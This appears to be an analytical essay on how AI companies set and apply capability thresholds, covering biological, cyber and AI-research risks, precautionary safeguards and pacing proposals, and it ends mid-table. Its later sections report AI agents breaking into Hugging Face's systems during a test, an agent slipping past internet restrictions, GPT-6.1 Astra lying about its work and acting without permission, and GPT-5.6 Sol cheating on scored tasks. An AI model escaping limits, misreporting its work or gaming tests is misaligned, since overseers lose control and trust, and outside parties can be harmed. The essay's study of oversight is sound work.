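OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines capability thresholds in words, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Testing this ability directly would be unsafe, so OpenAI runs automated tests of related skills, such as solving problems in laboratory work. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. This score, which OpenAI calls an indicative threshold, is an early-warning trigger based on a proxy for the dangerous ability.

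The score triggers a review but does not determine the outcome. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the scores along with other evidence, and can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as expert assessments or laboratory studies. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who can reject it. If they decide a model has reached the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them during development.

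If every score stays below its indicative threshold, the group can conclude that the model is not dangerous and end its inquiry, even if the tests underestimate what the model can do. To guard against underestimates, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and gives it the best tools available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find ways to make the model perform better. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

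Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels" in words and sets alert thresholds on early-warning tests, so that an alert should come before a model reaches one of those levels.

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed scores. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, the company publishes a report every three to six months with its evidence, its conclusion on each threshold, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

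### What the thresholds describe

The table gives Anthropic's thresholds as of July 2026, OpenAI's as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025.

| Company and level | Biological (and chemical) threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help for people "with basic technical backgrounds" in making or obtaining and using such weapons | None |
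| Anthropic, novel weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new weapons require | None |
| OpenAI, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important software flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a biological threat without human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
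| Google DeepMind, first level | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Help with high-impact attacks that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |

None of these thresholds contains a test score or a probability of harm. Their numbers describe the size of the harm or the people involved. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's footnotes on novel weapons describe an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

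Two experts could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. If a model raised a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the risk from each novice would double, but the change would be far too small to detect in any test with volunteers. OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether such an increase counts as meaningful.

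The companies specify a fixed baseline to compare a model with. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools, and Anthropic's baseline for its novel weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline is important because if a company compared each new model with the best one already on the market, each might add only a little help and none would cross the threshold, however much help they gave in total.

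The largest difference between the companies is that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its earlier policy kept cyber operations under assessment without making them a formal category, and a February 2026 rewrite removed them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not explain this, and suggest that it may consider cyber attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model that reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber would not cross any threshold at Anthropic for that reason alone, so Anthropic could restrict the model but its policy would not require it to.

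### Grades for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each company's score on each criterion with quotations and reasons.

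Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
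| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last row covers how companies set thresholds, and its highest score is the lowest of any row. No company scored as much as 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Under Stelling and colleagues' standard, a company should set a risk threshold, pair each measurable warning sign with a measurable standard for safeguards, and leave a margin for surprises. Nuclear engineers work in much the same order, from a safety limit back to a setpoint.

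They also found that most companies promised only that they "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Vague promises reduce legal risk, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, and a company is less likely to violate a promise that commits it to little.

The grades measure whether a company has made a written commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. The criteria follow a scheme that one of the graders, Siméon Campos, had already proposed with others, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with that scheme. Anthropic replaced its policy two months after it was graded.

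### The first activations

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and required stricter ones as models became more capable. ASL-3 consists mainly of filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, limits on who can be exempted from those filters, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic first activated it in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4.

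Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having shown that the model could help a novice make a weapon. Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who later led the rewrite of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. That was sufficient because the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time allowed release with ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This was a *precautionary activation*, in which a company applies a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed it.

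OpenAI did the same for biology. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company began strengthening its safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software, as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, again as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first High model in cyber.

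All three decisions make sense under the cost-loss rule if the safeguards cost little compared with the harm. Anthropic (2026) describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. The policy also led the company to build defences it might otherwise have neglected. Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritised the filters largely because of the policy, and that making them work took cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

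But when a company adds safeguards as a precaution, it gives outsiders only weak evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince other companies and governments to act. Its models now pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". This uncertainty was enough to justify adding filters to its own products, but not to persuade governments to restrict the industry.

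### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A direct way to reduce the ambiguity is to test whether AI helps people do the laboratory work. A randomised trial that Anthropic supported, published in February 2026, gave 153 novices a set of biological tasks. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About four people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the group without it.

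The researchers also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help may therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

The trial is good evidence that the models did not enable most novices to finish the sequence, but weak evidence against a smaller effect, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have shown no statistically significant difference about seven times in ten. A doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying to make weapons.

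The results also came too late to apply to the newest models. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic notes that more powerful ones are available by the time such studies end. If a dangerous ability doubled every four months, a trigger based on an eight-month trial would have to be set at a quarter of the level of one based on a quick test.

Whether ASL-3 was a false alarm is therefore still unknown. Shortly before the trial's results came out, Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic had no compelling evidence of high risk. He thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to win support for global action.

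### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

Cyber abilities are easier to measure because a tester can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine. Such tests gave OpenAI stronger evidence when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It tightened security controls, began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new controls. This too was precautionary activation, but only in part. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not yet declared that Astra had reached that level, and work that met the new controls continued.

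OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the declaration on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI was concerned that test material was in the training data. It therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. While working on these, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

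Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It built an attack on the browser that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

The declaration therefore depended on what Astra had done, not on a score above a cutoff, and it was much less precautionary than the earlier ones. It still involved some judgement, because the threshold requires such attacks on "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples concern browser software and one operating system. The threshold's alternative condition, novel attacks carried out from a general goal, is no more precise.

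The framework left OpenAI even more discretion over what to do next. In April 2025 the company had published standards for safeguards at the High level but none for the Critical level, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it promised a revision, but on 1 September it still assessed Astra against the 2025 thresholds. In the announcement, OpenAI set its own requirements for the safeguards, which had to prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened systems and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI judged that the safeguards met these requirements and began to release Astra on 3 September.

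At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, with wider access for defenders to follow. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In practice, a trick that fails once tends to fail again, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

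These safeguards also cause false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's changes to its policy

Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer between the level that set off an alarm and the dangerous level. The policy measured this buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. The company was to test again after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model that just missed the alarm at one test would have four times the effective compute by the next, leaving room for only a further 1.5-fold increase while the company responded.

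In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because nobody could confidently predict the right buffer. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it finished one round of tests three days late. The company lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. These reasons are fair, but a longer interval calls for a wider buffer, and the new policy required only an informal estimate of how fast abilities would grow.

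On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It said the main danger was many people getting around the filters, not an employee stealing the model. That may be correct, but the company relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, since it activated ASL-3 the same month.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide them. The new policy drops that commitment and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

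Anthropic's main reason was that if one company paused, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace, and the company that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also doubted it could meet the stricter levels alone. The research organisation RAND judges that the strongest security standard for AI models, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought that Anthropic's models might reach the relevant abilities within two years, and that protecting them well enough would require the company to stop development, perhaps for years.

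Another of Anthropic's reasons is that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has reached a threshold if doing so means a pause or very expensive safeguards. The French employers who declared 49 staff had a similar incentive, but an AI company also designs the test. Anthropic hopes that removing the penalty will lead its own staff to make more honest assessments.

The old promise was already conditional, because from its second version the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from its existing safeguards and adds more if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to delay development if it alone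 has a model that can largely automate AI research and no competitor is close.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. They thought it made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since reporting high risk would attract less attention than breaking the promise. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and eventually decided that it was better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. They still objected that the company sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can also tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety.

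The honesty argument is good, but the thresholds now trigger much less. When a model crosses the threshold from known to novel weapons, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of requests and to advise governments on specific threats. Security against well-resourced attackers would be a more demanding response, but it is only a recommendation for the industry.

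### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a similar exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere.

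That holds for a threat such as help with a known weapon, where an attacker needs only one unguarded model. It is less convincing if a second unguarded model would reach many more people. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI limits this effect by requiring that its own safeguards remain stronger, but the least careful competitor would still determine how far those safeguards could fall.

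The same year, the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a more basic objection, calling the High standard for safeguards "super vague". The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no probability that would count as sufficient.

The 2025 revision also removed a category. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle persuasion through its rules for users. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does include harmful manipulation among its risk tiers.

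### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI stopped using its leading models in its research systems for any work that could run code or reach the internet, then restored each kind of work as it became safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

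Astra had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI said it was also slowing down because Astra might have reached the Critical level, but the attack, rather than any score or capability threshold, triggered the two-week pause.

OpenAI later introduced a trigger with a time limit. Automated monitors now check its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

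It did not prevent another incident in September, when an agent used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to send a question to a public chatbot. The company then paused training of its most capable models. A few days later it decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which also describes the pause.

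GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training OpenAI had paused. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that it had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people intend. It was more often dishonest about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model only weeks earlier, so one model's good results did not reliably predict how the next would do.

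The framework's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do, so they would not have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose problem was how it behaved. OpenAI has since published guidelines for deciding whether a training run is safe enough to start. They call for written evidence on the remaining risks, a record of dissenting views, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz welcomed them but wanted the board and technical staff to have a veto as well. He also argued that OpenAI should count any attempt by a model to break its restrictions as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. That would warn the company before an agent reached anyone else's systems.

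## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI also set thresholds for models that speed up the development of AI itself. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes the end point of this process, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system becoming able to design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

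AI that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to respond to every other danger. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If progress were twice as fast throughout the twelve-month delay in the earlier examples, the safe trigger level would fall from 1/8 of the danger point to 1/64. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the fast period might come just when extremely dangerous new abilities appear.

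There is no obvious point at which to intervene, because building a model involves many tasks. Anthropic divides them into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, and research, such as deciding what to try next. AI takes over these tasks gradually, and often only in part. Automating any one task also has a limited effect. If finding bugs takes a tenth of a team's time, automating it completely makes the team at most 11 per cent faster.

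### How the companies define the thresholds

The table summarises the definitions in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do, or have caused |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (until February 2026) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (until February 2026) | Fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one year |
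| Anthropic, current | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams; the test is a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI |
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

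Anthropic expressed its older AI R&D-5 threshold in effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth at that rate in a single year would be a 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, increase.

A threshold based on acceleration triggers late, because nobody can confirm that a faster pace is sustained until it has lasted for some time. If Anthropic waited for six months of doubled progress, its models would by then have made a year's progress at the old pace. Three months at OpenAI's fivefold pace would amount to 15 months of progress. OpenAI calls this second condition for Critical a lagging indicator. The first condition, an AI agent that is better than a human scientist, could be met earlier, but someone has to judge when that has happened. OpenAI aims to build something close to such an agent, an AI researcher, by March 2028.

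A threshold based on full automation has a different weakness, because research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was low, partly because the argument overlooked this possibility. The report also relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much about the risk.

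### A quarter of the work, but less than twice the speed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Yet that same month a system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, found no sustained twofold acceleration.

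Both can be true because the index measures who leads the work, while the threshold concerns how fast the models improve. If Claude did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly, people would still have to do the other 74 per cent, so the work would go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, which could raise the pace beyond these limits.

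Claude may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. If people keep doing 100 units of work and Claude adds 35, Claude leads 26 per cent of the total. Those 35 units are probably experiments that the staff thought less promising, so progress would increase by less than 35 per cent.

The index is also hard to check because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If a newer model classed a task as led by Claude where an older one had classed it as assisted, the index would rise without any change in the research. Having people rate a sample of the same tasks each time would reveal this drift. Still, rating errors alone are unlikely to explain the share's rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, and a company could use the index as an early warning while it waits to see whether models improve faster.

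### Did Anthropic's progress double?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing the company's benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress was about twice as fast in the year since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, as measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

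| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

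The first figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the second from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the alternative analyses from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because it included models that Anthropic had trained but not released, so a trigger based only on public models would have relied on a lower estimate at the same moment.

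Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This is less clear if the acceleration has to be attributable to AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. At that share, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to have doubled it. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, though it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

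The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's older definition used average progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR's comparison begins in March 2024. If progress was faster after that date than before, the current pace would be a larger multiple of the older average. But METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

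The central estimate is so close to two that the result of applying a bright-line rule would depend on which models are included and how the credit is divided. Outsiders can't settle this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions by saying that the missing evidence would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would report within weeks on where it stood against its own policy.

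METR also took 85 days to investigate and publish its results. At twice the old pace, that was long enough for progress that would previously have taken more than five months.

### Reasons to think the acceleration is still weak

The estimate of 1.4 times is the best statistical evidence for the sceptics. METR gave two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

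The benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate improvement in research, where it is often unclear whether an idea was good. Naam makes a similar objection to METR's time horizons. There is also less sign of a change in public models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at those models could argue that the rate of improvement had not changed, apart from a single jump with the Mythos model.

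Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort. The two figures need not conflict. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and did nothing for the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.85 times as fast.

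Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, used a similar bottleneck argument to interpret Anthropic's growing code output. If coding takes half of researchers' time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, faster coding can at most double the output. A larger increase would imply that the other work had also sped up, or that each piece of code now needed less of it. It would not show that the extra code was as valuable as the rest. One reader replied that faster coding let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

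Better software accounted for about half of AI progress over five years, according to a guess in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, and more computing power accounted for the rest. If that split still holds and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software progress would have to become three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. The post also lists factors that could slow software progress, such as diminishing returns and expensive experiments, but treats none of them as decisive.

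METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further gains over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Human researchers still lead most of the work and use AI as an assistant, so the evidence better supports a real but uncertain acceleration than a process that already runs by itself.

### Three readings for one model

METR's time horizon, which may seem a simpler trigger, has also become harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated on the tasks, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR said that none of these estimates was robust.

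Suppose a company had set a trigger at 40 hours, and that horizons double every four months.

| Reading | Result at a 40-hour trigger | Distance from the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | Does not fire | About 7 months before it |
| 71 hours | Fires | About 3 months after it |
| Over 270 hours | Fires | At least 11 months after it |

The lowest and highest readings are more than 18 months of growth apart, which is longer than the twelve-month delay in the earlier examples. There is also no obviously correct way to score the cheating. A model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives finding a flaw in a test the same credit as a week of software work. If a company chose the scoring rule only after seeing the results, it could choose whether its trigger fired.

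A 40-hour trigger is also unsuitable because a trigger has to be within the range that the test can measure. *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying that an earlier model, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. With three doublings during the delay, a 16-hour trigger gives enough warning only if the danger point is at least 128 hours. METR has added longer tasks since then, but Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

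### The July letter and the Institute for Progress

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, breaks their case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good way to deal with those risks.

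*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) accepts that there is evidence for rapid progress towards automating AI research, but says it is less clear how much this would accelerate AI capabilities or how severe the risks would be. If pacing becomes necessary, it proposes first specifying thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a threshold is exceeded, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

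This response is easier to justify at a low threshold than a complete halt would be, because it would produce useful safety work even if the alarm were false. It also needs preparation, since a government can't apply a threshold to company research it can't see. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend more disclosure now, through measures meant to impose little burden even if automated research never becomes dangerous. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation.

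They also describe two bills in Congress that would help with this. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the government regular confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The second bill would give the government earlier notice than a test of sustained acceleration would, although companies could disagree about what counts as material.

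In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project thinks the best system in principle would be a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors, because every other measure is an imperfect proxy. For example, companies could be required to keep the existential risk they incur below 1 per cent per month, which would still allow about 11 per cent over a year. The project acknowledges that this system would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently. An assessor who cannot tell whether the pace of progress has doubled would struggle to distinguish a monthly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent.

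### Anthropic's speed limit and delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals for slowing down. The proposals illustrate three kinds of trigger for action: a number, such as a twofold acceleration; an event, such as the completion of a new model; and a fixed date, such as one before which training may not begin.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" that would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successor. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026) notes in his newsletter that safety and security work is exempt and that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

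Research continues during the wait because staff can keep using the previous model. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, or roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, if each new model made research 10 per cent faster, a 14-day wait would lower the average pace by about 3 per cent, and waits of 60 to 90 days would lower it by about 13 to 18 per cent. If each model instead doubled the pace, a 14-day wait would lower the average by about 17 per cent and a 60-day wait by about 60 per cent.

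This rule has the advantage of slowing development only slightly while AI contributes little to research, and more as AI's contribution grows, without anyone having to measure the acceleration. But someone still has to decide which models count. A company could release improvements in small steps and argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. To prevent this, the law would need a fixed baseline, like those the companies' biological thresholds already have.

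Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay wasn't prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security problems.

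A delay set by the calendar needs no measurement, so a faulty test cannot trigger it late, but it also does not depend on whether the danger is near. Here the date determines when Anthropic will review its safeguards, and the company itself judges whether they are good enough. Amodei's fifth principle would give that decision to regulators. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, they could block the training or use of models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

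### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

*People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argues that people could lose control even of an AI system that shares their goals if it became too much more intelligent than they are. It proposes a series of capability thresholds and would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The requirements for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or whether people can still oversee what models do.

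OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

The measure can improve smoothly and has no maximum score, unlike a test with a fixed set of tasks, but it is difficult to compare between companies. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both give the whole word the same probability, yet the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second has a perplexity of 4. Companies would have to agree on the text and on a common unit, such as characters, before they could share a threshold.

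Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this problem and also that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity threshold would therefore share a weakness with compute thresholds, since a model could become much better at research while the measured number stayed the same.

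OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures over time, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from its internal code. The essay does not give a value for the first limit, name anyone to verify compliance or propose a penalty for passing the limit without safeguards.

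## What the cases share and how to design a trigger for AI

In each of the seven cases below, an institution supplied at least some of the parts that OpenAI's proposal leaves out, and something still went wrong.

| Case | What is measured | Who measures it | What follows automatically | How the trigger failed | What people did or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperinflation accounting | Price rises over three years; also behaviour, under IAS 29 | National statistics offices | New accounting method under the US rule; a judgement under IAS 29 | Late in Ghana; false data in Argentina | Companies asked for clarification, but the standard stayed the same |
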